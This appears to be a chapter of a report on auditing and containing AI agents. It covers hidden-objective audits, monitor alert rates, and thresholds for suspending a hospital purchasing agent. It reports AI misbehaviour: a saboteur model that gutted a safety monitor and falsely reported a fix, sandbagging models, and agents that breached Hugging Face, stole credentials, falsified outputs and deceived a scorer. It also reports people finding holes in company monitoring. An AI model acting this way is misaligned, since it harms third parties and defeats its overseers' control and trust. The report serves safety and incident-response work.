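Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an investigator agent that played the same game with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. In one example, it inspected the model's internals, hypothesized that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by testing. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* gives a range of 10–13%. The agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings,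 which raised the success rate to 42%.

Each run took three to eight hours, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Boyer's (2025) reading-group notes on Anthropic's work. The combining agent started from ten randomly chosen reports. Ten parallel runs would take three to eight hours, plus the time to combine them, and would use 30 to 80 agent-hours in total. There seems to be no published price for this kind of audit.

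If each report has a 13% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of ten is right is

$$1 - 0.87^{10} \approx 0.75$$

The combined agent succeeded only 42% of the time, so it probably often saw the correct answer and chose another. More runs would give the hospital more candidate goals, but someone would still have to work out which one was real.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning, and Boyer's notes suggest that an auditing agent needed at least one of them. A hospital that can only exchange text with its purchasing agent would have neither. The success rates could also overstate how well the auditing agent would do on other models, because Anthropic used this game both to develop the agent and to test it.

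Another of Anthropic's agents looked for bad behaviour by talking with a model. It worked from 255 instructions, tried each twice, and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. But researchers had planted them through system prompts rather than training, and the agent sometimes used the system prompt to find them. Even so, it struggled with subtle behaviours such as self-promotion and deliberately poor research. A small bias towards full warehouses would be similarly easy to miss.

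The investigator agent had a similar weakness on models in real use. Boyer reports that it found models producing harmful content but missed subtler problems, including blackmail and excessive agency (taking more initiative than the user wants). An agent that cancels transfers without being asked may well be showing excessive agency.

### Which tools helped on which models

Sheshadri and colleagues built *AuditBench* to test whether the tools used in a single auditing game would work on other models. Its 56 models combine the 14 implanted behaviours with different kinds of training. Some models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others from 40,000 documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, and a tougher version of this training also penalised confessions.

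The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write up to 25,000 tokens before naming ten possible behaviours, and a run counted as a success if any of the ten was correct. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool set. The table gives the average success rate across all models.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
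| A helper model writes many pieces of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model has the target write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the opening words of many of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Changing the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations, so customers could use them, although some commercial services may not allow all of these ways of prompting. When the auditor, rather than a helper model, had to write the text for the target to continue, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two-thirds of those runs it never used the tool.

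Success rates varied widely between models. Across all tools, auditors succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, but only 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from demonstrations and received the tougher training. On the latter models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or changed activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but on average they lowered it on models with the tougher training.

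A purchasing agent with a bad goal probably learned it from examples or rewards rather than from documents describing the goal, so the lower figures seem safer to rely on.

Sometimes a tool made an audit much more successful. One model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. On models with the milder training, the auditor followed that clue and found the favouritism in at least 14 of 16 runs.

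Tools could also mislead the auditor. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have. In a crisis, a false confession could persuade a tired team to shut down a system that had only misread a stock feed. Auditors that read Petri's results asked the target about a third as many questions, and often used them to pursue suspicions raised by Petri, such as self-preservation.

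Every *AuditBench* model had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often an auditor would wrongly report one in a model that had none. Allowing ten guesses is also lenient, because an operator with ten possible goals still has to test them, perhaps by rerunning the episode under conditions where those goals would lead to different actions.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

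Newer methods give auditors somewhere to start. Kocher and colleagues, writing in August 2026, compare a model with the version that existed before its last round of training. Both versions give every possible next word a score, called a logit. For a word $v$ following some text $x$, the change is

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{new}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{old}}(x)$$

The method computes this over a large sample of ordinary web text and lists the words that most often received the biggest boosts. A model trained on documents about baking cakes may favour "cake" even in text about something else. On models with many planted biases, a single pass found words related to roughly a third of those biases.

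If the developer of the purchasing agent did this and found "reserve" and "stockpile" near the top, the words would suggest a goal worth testing for. They wouldn't show that the agent had that goal, because training an agent to manage a warehouse honestly would probably boost the same words.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compares a model's internal features with those of reference models. The researchers planted three goals, one of which was to promote a fictional dessert brand. The feature for the planted goal ranked first in all six paired runs. But the ranking relied on comparing text in which the goal appeared with text in which it didn't, so the researchers already knew how to trigger it. Auditors called in after an incident have a similar advantage, because the cancelled transfers are examples of the behaviour they need to explain.

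### Planted goals and real ones

All these success rates come from goals that researchers planted, so they may overstate how well an audit would detect a goal that arose during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow extra training changes a small, readable part of a model, which could make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that emerged more gradually.

Planting a goal can also damage the model, which affects how much auditors can learn from the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, used several methods to train medical biases into versions of an open-weight model. Some versions chose low doses for Asian patients, some leaned towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, and some preferred aggressive treatment for young patients. An AI auditor examined 163 versions that had learned their bias well enough. It saw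 ten biased answers from each and had 15 turns to work out what was wrong.

Among the versions with a racial bias, those that kept more of their medical knowledge revealed more about the bias, both in their written reasoning and in their activations. If this pattern holds generally, a damaged test model could make auditing look harder than it is. But among the versions with a gender bias, those that kept more of their conversational ability revealed less in their activations. These correlations point in different directions, so nobody can simply adjust a success rate from an auditing game up or down for a real model.

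The more often a version's written reasoning mentioned its bias, the more likely the auditor was to find that bias from text alone (correlation 0.79). An audit by conversation may therefore miss the same goals that a reader of the reasoning trace would miss. This is a particular concern with models such as GPT-6 Astra, which write down less of their reasoning.

### When an audit finds nothing

Suppose the operator thinks there is a 10% chance that her agent has an unintended goal, and an audit finds none. If the chance beforehand is $p$, and the audit would detect a share $s$ of such goals, the chance afterwards is

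$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective, and an audit then finds nothing. With the 42% success rate of Anthropic's combined agents, the chance falls to about 6%. With the 22.2% rate for the hardest *AuditBench* models, it falls only to about 8%. Both results assume that the audit never reports a hidden objective in a model that has none. If it sometimes did, a clean result would lower the chance by less.

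The auditors should therefore report which goals they looked for and how. They should report that the agent was confused only if they have separate evidence, such as a stock feed that returned zero and reruns in which the agent did not place the order when given the correct figure.

A goal that appears only in a crisis is even harder to detect. If a behaviour occurred in one of every 1,000 test conversations, an auditor who ran 2,100 of them would have about an 88% chance of seeing it at least once. If it occurs only during a shortage, running more conversations without one won't help. The auditor has to invent a case where keeping the warehouse full conflicts with supplying patients, or find the goal in the training data or the model's internals.

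### What an audit done beforehand provides

An audit done before the flood can take days without putting patients at risk. Anthropic already does a version of this before it releases a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether it works.

Researchers prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work. One of the three, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, emptied the lists of patterns that the monitor searched for and reported the problem fixed. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations from roughly 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, one of the researchers, hadn't been told which versions were saboteurs and had two hours to identify them. He judged all five versions correctly. The two hours don't include the time spent generating the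 conversations.

The automated auditor's summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had correctly flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but these did not stand out from thousands of less serious oddities when it combined the results. Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A hospital that asks its developer for audit results should ask for the worst examples as well as the averages.

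This test was easy in one respect, because the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide. Kocher and colleagues describe a harder game, run by Taylor and colleagues in 2025, in which auditors had to tell two models that deliberately did badly on certain tasks from three that didn't. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly. Both games involved few models, and even catching three saboteurs out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, by the same kind of calculation that applied to clean reruns.

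One of the two innocent models gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, and both made some errors that an automated grader counted as possible subtle sabotage. Responders who know how often a harmless version of a model makes a suspicious mistake are less likely to read too much into one.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives customers some of this information. If the hospital's agent ran on Astra, the operator could use the card's findings on blocked actions and near-empty traces within minutes. The blank trace before the cancelled transfers would be fairly ordinary for this model. An attempt to get past an automated reviewer would justify more suspicion, because Astra never made one in OpenAI's tests.

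Anyone running an agent should be careful about turning a test result into a probability that the agent has an unintended goal. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to test how often models cheated on impossible coding tasks. In one case, giving the auditor transcripts and a description of a related test raised the average cheating score from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale, and the description alone produced most of the increase. In another, giving the auditor real software to draw on cut the score from 4.8 to 1.3. The models under test hadn't changed, so the scores depended heavily on what the auditor was given.

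Treutlein and colleagues likewise treat their scores as useful for comparing models but meaningless as absolute rates. A developer can reasonably say that a new version cheats less than the last one on the same tests. When it gives responders a starting probability to combine with evidence from the incident, it should give a wide range and say which tests the range came from.

The most useful tests would resemble the hospital's own emergencies. Before the agent goes live, the developer and the hospital could simulate a few hundred shortages using the real system prompt and imitation suppliers. In some, sending fluid to the clinics would empty the warehouse while patients there waited. In others, the stock feed would be wrong. They could test probes and live monitors on the same runs, record how often each raises a false alarm, and keep the earlier version of the model for comparison. They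 would have to repeat the work after each update to the model.

During the flood, the operator could then look up the drill most similar to the cancelled transfers. If the agent had sent the fluid in nearly all runs with accurate stock figures but cancelled in most runs with a faulty feed, she would have good reason to check the feed first. If it had regularly cancelled even with accurate figures, she would know the problem predated the flood.

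## Analyst hours and automated reading

Every method so far depends at some point on somebody reading what the agent wrote, and an agent that works for days can write far more than a person can read. A transcript of three million tokens is about 2.25 million words. At 250 words a minute, reading it takes

$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000 \times 0.75}{250} = 9{,}000 \text{ minutes} = 150 \text{ hours}$$

or nearly four working weeks. A thousand such transcripts would take 150,000 hours, which is about 83 years of full-time work for one person. To finish within one eight-hour shift, a company would need 18,750 readers.

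These sizes are realistic, since the July attack on Hugging Face left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them longer than this. The reading speed may be too high. Wijk and colleagues found the agents' messages and snippets of reasoning hard to interpret without much surrounding context, partly because the agents had written their messages as folder names, using abbreviations joined by underscores. But a reader can skip long stretches of program output, so the true figure could be well above or below 150 hours.

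An hour of purchasing might produce only 10,000 tokens, so the hospital's operator may never face this problem, but her agent's developer will if a hundred hospitals call during the same flood.

### What a random sample can find

Sampling works well for common behaviour. If a share $f$ of transcripts contains some behaviour, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen transcripts include at least one example is $1-(1-f)^n$. The July agents falsified tool outputs in about 7% of the transcripts, so a random sample of 30 would have had an 89% chance of including at least one transcript with a falsified output. Reading 30 transcripts of three million tokens each in full would still take 4,500 hours.

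Sampling random passages takes much less time. A person can read 100 passages of 1,000 tokens each in five hours. But if the purchasing agent's decision to skip the signature fills only one passage of a three-million-token transcript, the sample has only a 3% chance of including it. Random passages are useful for estimating how often an agent does something, but to find one particular decision, an investigator has to search the transcript.

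### Search, label, rank, check

The search usually begins with keywords. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the hacking test. To find those that had used the main message board, it searched their transcripts for the name of the board's folder followed by "zz", the letters agents used to begin their messages. 1,196 transcripts matched.

A keyword search misses anything worded differently, so investigators should also look at what it leaves out. The folder held about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with "zz". Wijk and colleagues examined the rest with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that those entries did not look like deliberate communication. Agents had also exchanged messages in other parts of the system, but OpenAI estimates that this folder held at least 95% of the message traffic.

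Next, a language model reads the remaining text and labels passages according to a written question, such as whether the agent acknowledges a limit and then overrides it. The speed depends on how many tokens per minute the provider lets the investigators process. OpenAI initially allowed Wijk and colleagues 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 400 million. A thousand transcripts of three million tokens each total three billion tokens, so one pass would take 75 minutes at the lower rate and under eight at the higher. Analysis agents also reread passages and write reports, which uses more of the allowance. Wijk and colleagues describe their limits as unusually high, so a hospital should not expect to get them.

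Those three billion tokens make three million passages of 1,000 tokens each. If the model flags one in every thousand, people need 150 hours to read all 3,000 flagged passages, but only five hours to read the 100 ranked highest. However, a model that ranks passages by how alarming they sound would put Claude's remark about a demon near the top and a quiet decision to cancel a transfer near the bottom. Ranking by what the agent did next is safer.

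Finally, people check the flagged passages in context, along with a random sample of the unflagged ones. If they read 300 unflagged passages and find nothing, the model has probably missed the behaviour in less than 1% of all unflagged passages. But 1% of three million is 30,000 passages, so a decisive sentence could easily go undetected.

There is no overall error rate for the July investigation's analysis agents, but their known mistakes included invented findings and missing data. When they flagged an agent as having considered warning a human, they were right only about half the time. The model that sorted the board's messages was especially unreliable at distinguishing direct attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so the investigators merged the two categories. Merging them did no harm to a count of cheating, but an inquiry into motive often needs finer distinctions.

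The checking was also slow. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages and often failed to highlight the most important findings. At 400 words a page, reading those pages once would take more than 26 hours. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. But they also think a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had.

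After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed an even larger set of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by 30 July it had reported three break-ins. These involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, according to Anthropic's breakdown, quoted in a blog entry by Willison (2026). A detector that caught all six and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would have produced 141 false alarms, which people could check in a few days. A 5% false positive rate would have produced about 7,000.

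### Monitors that read as the agent works

A live monitor does the labelling while the agent is still running. Before July, OpenAI had monitors that read reasoning traces, but it used them mainly to watch its staff's use of coding agents rather than research runs like the hacking test. It has since extended them to training and evaluations of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools.

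OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor detects concerning activity, though detection may come some time after the agent acted. The most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Meeting both targets would mean a pause within about an hour of detection. OpenAI's report does not include measured response times.

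The alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, but responders did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37. At 14:43 the agents stole credentials that they used to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. By 15:59 they had full control of one of the underlying machines. A pause by about 13:00, roughly an hour after the alert, would have prevented both, if the responders had known what to pause. The alert concerned unusual requests to OpenAI's systems, and staff only later connected it to the hacking test. OpenAI is now building a tool that can halt evaluations by workload, agent or type of task.

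Staff can only investigate every alert within 30 minutes if there aren't too many. The incident report gives neither the number of alerts nor the monitor's false positive rate, but OpenAI's simulated coding tasks provide a rough guide. GPT-5.6 Sol was flagged for serious misbehaviour about once every 743 tasks. A company running 100,000 such tasks a day would get about 135 flags, and at half an hour each they would occupy eight or nine people full time. GPT-6 Astra's rate would produce about 63. Hacking tests with impossible tasks would probably produce far more flags.

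### Would OpenAI have had a day's warning?

OpenAI claims that if its current monitor of reasoning traces had been running in July, it would have caught "the initial relevant activity" and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't identify that activity or say exactly when the monitor would have paged the team, but readers can use the company's timeline to work out what the claim implies.

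Hugging Face's server first disclosed private files at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. If that was the breach, the page would have gone out before 04:38 on 10 July, at least five hours before an agent found and shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials. Responders could then have stopped the runs before the agents could get in. If OpenAI instead counts from the first command an agent ran on a Hugging Face server, at 16:07 on 11 July, the page could have come more than six hours after the agents got those credentials. The agents reached the open internet just after midnight on 8 July, so on either reading the claim could be true even if the monitor missed the first two days of activity.

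The claim is plausible because these agents wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI describes their reasoning as highly explicit even about attempts to deceive the scorer. But the company whose systems failed made this claim after the fact. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight improved its searches of old runs for this kind of behaviour, and the monitor may have benefited in the same way. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless runs the monitor would have flagged that week. The outside investigators didn't check the claim. Their agreed questions excluded OpenAI's planned remedies, and they didn't see its report before publication.

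Paging staff might not have stopped the attack either, since they let the run continue after the alert of 27 June. The new rule would have been more useful in that case than an earlier alert, because it makes pausing the default unless staff can show that the alert is false.

OpenAI makes two further claims about safeguards that it uses in its products but had not applied to these agents. One is that its filters for dangerous hacking would have flagged the agents' responses as unsafe. This is much weaker evidence, because the test asked the agents to hack, so a filter that flags hacking would also flag an agent that stayed within the rules.

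The other claim concerns auto-review, in which a second model checks actions that need elevated permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Auto-review is more useful than an alert because it can block an action. But the actions it misses could still cause trouble when agents work quickly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or one every 12 seconds. If every action had needed approval and the reviewer had wrongly approved 1% of them, 176 would have gone through.

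The July agents were trying to fool an imagined scorer and made little effort to evade human reviewers. A model trying to evade a monitor would be harder to catch. METR says that in October 2026 one of its employees and one from Redwood Research reported finding a number of new vulnerabilities during three weeks of trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring. A METR employee had also found several in Anthropic's monitoring and security systems in March.

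Monitors also need accurate logs. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see, although Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool outputs in the transcripts they received. METR now argues that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

### An alert is not an explanation

OpenAI's monitors look for behaviour such as deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get round safeguards. An alert doesn't establish why the agent acted as it did. If the purchasing agent skipped the signature, a monitor could raise the same alert whether the agent had misread the rule or deliberately ignored it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says developers may first learn of a misaligned system by catching a bad action, and therefore argues for a follow-up investigation.

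Anthropic's quick explanation of its break-ins differed greatly from its later, more careful one. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* quotes the company's admission that in July it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". In September, Anthropic also drew on reruns and an analysis of activations, and blamed the model's recklessness and biased reasoning. Responders who accepted the July account would have concentrated on fixing the test environment, when the model also needed attention.

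### Months to notice, weeks to explain

Other incidents from 2026 had similar delays. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates Anthropic's three break-ins to between April and July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a security test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

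| Case | Occurrence | Discovery | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' first message board | First message on 12 May | An internal team saw it around 26 May | 26 August |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI connected it to its agents on 20 July | 26 August |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | April to July | Late July | 30 July, revised in September |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | Before 4 August | AISI reported it on 4 August | Anthropic's was still to come in September |

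The longest delay came before anyone started looking. The earliest of Anthropic's break-ins went unreported for at least three months, and the company searched for such cases only because OpenAI had disclosed one. The search then took at most nine days. Automated reading can therefore greatly speed up discovery, but a company that uses it only after hearing of problems elsewhere will still find out late. A live monitor avoids this delay because nobody has to decide to start a search.

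Faster reading would not have helped much with OpenAI's message board. The first message, an agent's request for a missing file, appeared on 12 May, and a team at OpenAI noticed such messages within about two weeks. But by early July, the leaders of incident response had still not heard about them.

Explanations have taken weeks even with good access. Anthropic said on 31 August that it was still analysing both its own break-ins and the AISI case. It published its assessment of the break-ins in September but left the AISI case for later, although AISI had reported that case at least four weeks earlier.

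### METR's plan for root-cause investigations

On 28 July 2026, the day before its staff began work at OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log every incident systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least closely reviewing the work.

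Investigators have to choose which incidents to examine. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had documented 44 incidents at major developers by May, including escapes from test environments and fabricated results. If each took 28 days to investigate, as the Hugging Face incident did, a single team would need more than three years to investigate them all.

A full investigation under METR's plan would establish what the agents did, how their reasoning changed during the incident, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, find out whether it had appeared suddenly, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

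This requires more access than most outsiders get. They would need to run the models involved, see complete transcripts or the environments themselves, interview staff, and use a language model to search the training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. These tests are likely to be among the slowest steps because each one requires retraining a model.

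METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early ones to establish basic facts sooner. The 28-day Hugging Face investigation was fairly narrow, because the investigators couldn't run the main model or search its training data. Anthropic has since signed an extendable eight-week agreement with METR that covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

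### How long each method takes

In the table below, a defensible result is one that should survive a challenge from someone with the same evidence. "Est." marks a rough estimate, and "target" marks a company's goal. The other times come from published cases or from the reading and processing speeds given earlier.

| Method | First result | Defensible result | Staff and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a 10,000-token trace | 30 minutes | 2–4 hours, including checks against other logs (est.) | One reader with the raw trace |
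| Reading a three-million-token transcript | 1 hour with a keyword search (est.) | 150 hours to read it all, plus checks (est.) | One reader or a small team with the full transcript |
| Automated reading of 1,000 such transcripts | 8–75 minutes for one pass at the July rates | About 4 weeks, as in July | Three investigators, help from the developer, raw transcripts and a very large token allowance |
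| Live monitor | 30 minutes after detection (target) | 30 more minutes to rule out a false alarm (target), but no finding on motive | On-call staff with live access to traces and actions |
| Rerunning one decision | Minutes once the saved state loads (est.) | 1–2 days for a simple case (est.), over a month for Anthropic's break-ins | One or two engineers with the original model and saved state |
| Activation probe that is already trained | Minutes (est.) | None yet for confusion against goal pursuit | The developer's engineers, with the weights and exact text |
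| Hidden-objective audit | 3–8 hours for one run by an AI auditor | Several days (est.) | A small team with chat access, and preferably the training data |
| Full root-cause investigation | Several days for basic facts (est.) | Weeks or months (METR's est.) | Independent researchers with the models, transcripts, training data and staff interviews |

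## Choosing an action before the diagnosis is complete

The operator can't spend a day on reruns, let alone four weeks on a full investigation, while the agent keeps cancelling transfers. To choose sensibly, she only needs to judge whether goal pursuit is likely enough to justify the downsides of stopping the agent, and she can do that without being sure of its motive.

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent is pursuing an unintended goal. Let $F$ be the cost of suspending an agent that is merely confused, and $M$ the cost of leaving a goal-pursuing agent running. On average, suspending costs $(1-p)F$ and leaving the agent running costs $pM$. She should therefore suspend it when

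$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the disease. Pauker and Kassirer developed it for medicine in work that includes *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

$F$ and $M$ measure the difference in delayed treatments between suspending the agent and leaving it running. Suppose that over the next hour, suspending the agent and buying by telephone would delay 30 treatments, while leaving it running would delay 20 if it is confused and 120 if it is pursuing a goal. Then $F$ is 30 − 20 = 10 and $M$ is 120 − 30 = 90, so the threshold, $F/(F+M)$, is 10%.

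Confusion alone can justify suspension. If a confused agent would delay 40 treatments, the hospital is better off using the telephone whatever the agent's motive. $F$ is then negative, so the operator can suspend the agent without estimating $p$.

### One case in numbers

Suppose the operator puts $p$ at 20%. The oversized order looks like confusion, but she has no explanation for the cancelled transfers. The expected loss is $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$ if she suspends the agent and $0.2 \times 9 = 1.8$ if she leaves it running, so she suspends it now.

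Then she reads the trace. If a careful reading flags 80% of goal-pursuing agents and 20% of confused ones, then among 100 agents like hers, it would flag 16 of the 20 that are pursuing a goal and 16 of the 80 that are confused. A flag would therefore raise the probability of goal pursuit from 20% to 50%. Of the 68 agents not flagged, four would be pursuing a goal, so a reading without a flag would lower the probability to about 6%.

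If the reading flags the agent, she keeps it suspended. If it is clear, 6% is below the threshold and she can put the agent back to work. She uses the reading to decide whether to restore the agent, but she didn't need to wait for it before suspending the agent. Suspension doesn't make the reading any harder, because the transcript stays the same.

Pauker and Kassirer worked out the range of probabilities in which a test should affect treatment. By the same logic, this reading can change the operator's decision only if $p$ starts between about 3% and 31%. If $p$ started at 40%, a clear reading would lower it to 14%, which is still too high for her to restore the agent. She would need more evidence, such as reruns with accurate stock figures.

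All of these inputs are guesses. Doctors have the same difficulty, and *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on the best way to set a treatment threshold, despite several attempts. The operator can still compare her options at different values of $p$. If $p$ is 5%, suspending the agent has an expected loss 0.5 higher than leaving it running. If $p$ is 30%, leaving it running has the higher expected loss, by 2. Unless she has good reason to favour the low figure, she should suspend the agent.

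### When waiting is right

Now suppose the flood has also cut the telephone lines, so staff have to drive to suppliers. Working without the agent would delay 50 treatments an hour instead of 30. $F$ rises to 3, $M$ falls to 7, and the threshold becomes 30%. At a probability of 20%, the operator should leave the agent running while she reads its trace. The expected loss from waiting half an hour is $0.2 \times 7 \times 0.5 = 0.7$, compared with $0.8 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 1.2$ from suspending the agent for half an hour. If the reading flags the agent, the probability rises to 50% and she suspends it, so in this case the reading does determine her first response.

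Medical thresholds vary for similar reasons. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which doctors may treat even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly. But they want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

The threshold can also change while the operator waits. Suppose the clinics have enough fluid for two more hours. Once they run out, a goal-pursuing agent would delay 300 treatments an hour.

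| Situation | Delayed without the agent | Delayed by a confused agent | Delayed by a goal-pursuing agent | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephones work | 30 an hour | 20 an hour | 120 an hour | 10% |
| Telephones are down | 50 an hour | 20 an hour | 120 an hour | 30% |
| Telephones are down and the clinics have run out | 50 an hour | 20 an hour | 300 an hour | 11% |

A 20% chance of goal pursuit doesn't justify suspension during the first two hours, but it does after that, even if she has learned nothing new about the agent. So when she decides to wait, she should set a deadline and suspend the agent if she hasn't cleared it by the time the clinics run out.

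### When two alarms are worth little more than one

Suppose the developer runs a probe with the same error rates as the trace reading, and the probe also flags the agent. If the two results were independent, the second flag would multiply the odds by four again, raising the probability from 50% to 80%. Independence would mean that when the reader wrongly flags a confused agent, the probe is no more likely than usual to make the same mistake.

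A trace and a probe of the same model rarely meet that condition, because the model computed the activations while processing the same text. If the system prompt gave the agent a sinister character to play, the reader might be alarmed by its language and the probe might react to the same sentences. Once the reader has flagged the trace, the probe's alarm multiplies the odds only by

$$\frac{P(\text{probe alarm}\mid\text{trace flagged, goal pursuit})}{P(\text{probe alarm}\mid\text{trace flagged, confusion})}$$

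Suppose that among agents with flagged traces, the probe raises an alarm for 90% of the goal-pursuing ones and 60% of the confused ones. An alarm is then 1.5 times as likely for a goal-pursuing agent, so it raises the probability that the agent is goal-pursuing from 50% to 60%. Clear results from both the trace and the probe can be equally misleading, because the reader and a probe that mostly responds to the text could both miss a preference that the agent never wrote down.

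Copies of one model create a bigger version of this problem. Suppose five hospitals use the same agent and all five report cancelled transfers. If the operator treated each report as an independent flag, she would go from 20% to 99.6%. But the copies have the same weights and face the same flood, so if one misreads the situation, the others probably will too. For an average of $n$ measurements with correlation $\rho$ between them, the equivalent number of independent measurements is

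$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred copies are worth about two.

The agents in the July attack were even less independent, since they could read each other's messages and adopt each other's mistakes. Using a different model doesn't necessarily solve this. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on another internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. An investigator who saw two models gain the same access might infer that they shared a goal, when the second had found the first one's tools.

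Comparing copies is most informative when their circumstances differ. If agents at hospitals with working stock feeds also cancel transfers, a broken feed can't be the whole explanation. Records from outside the model also help, because the supplier's log of what the feed returned doesn't depend on how the model interpreted it.

### Pausing, narrowing, handing over and shutting down

In practice, the operator has more than the two options discussed so far, and they differ in how easily she can undo them and how much evidence they leave. The times below are rough estimates.

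| Response | Reversing it | Effect on later diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | Minutes, if its saved state is intact | Keeps the existing evidence but produces no new behaviour |
| Narrow its permissions | Minutes | Shows how the agent reacts to a limit, though the agent may realise that people are watching |
| Hand its work to a fallback | Hours, because staff must reconcile the orders | Keeps the agent's record, but stock and suppliers change, so a rerun needs a copy of the earlier state |
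| Shut it down fully | Hours or days, and impossible if staff delete its state | Can destroy working files, and locking away the weights prevents reruns and probes |

The operator can combine these options. In the main example, she would pause the agent and hand its work to staff with telephones. If the telephones were down, she could let the agent draft orders that only a person can send. The hospital would keep much of the agent's help, and an agent pursuing a goal could do less harm. This works only if the limit is outside the agent's control, because an agent that can edit its own permissions may restore them.

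A fallback that runs on the same model is a poor choice because it would probably misjudge the flood in the same way and may share any unintended goal the agent has.

OpenAI's response in July shows how careful containment can help diagnosis. When it took the compromised Artifactory system offline on 5 July, it preserved the system's storage. On 20 July its responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. OpenAI also arranged to preserve the agents' files in an outside account before removing them. Those files held credentials that helped link the attack to OpenAI, so deleting them first would have made that link harder to find.

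The research model is a harder case, because locking it away guarded against theft and accidental reuse but also prevented outside investigators from rerunning or probing it. Before locking a model away, a developer should save the exact weights, the surrounding software, the settings and the state of the affected agents. It should also set up an isolated machine on which a few named people can still run the model, perhaps with two of them approving each session. The developer can do all this after the agents have stopped, so it need not delay containment.

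### Contain first, ask about intent later?

The case for containing an agent before diagnosing it is that a short pause usually does little harm, while one that is pursuing a goal can do more harm the longer it runs. Responders who wait for an explanation may never act. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff knew what the agents were doing but not why, and let the run continue.

Emergency exercises offer some support for this. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four that they ran at the research organisation RAND with current and former US officials and policy analysts. Players had to advise the president on a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They learned only in the second round, set a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

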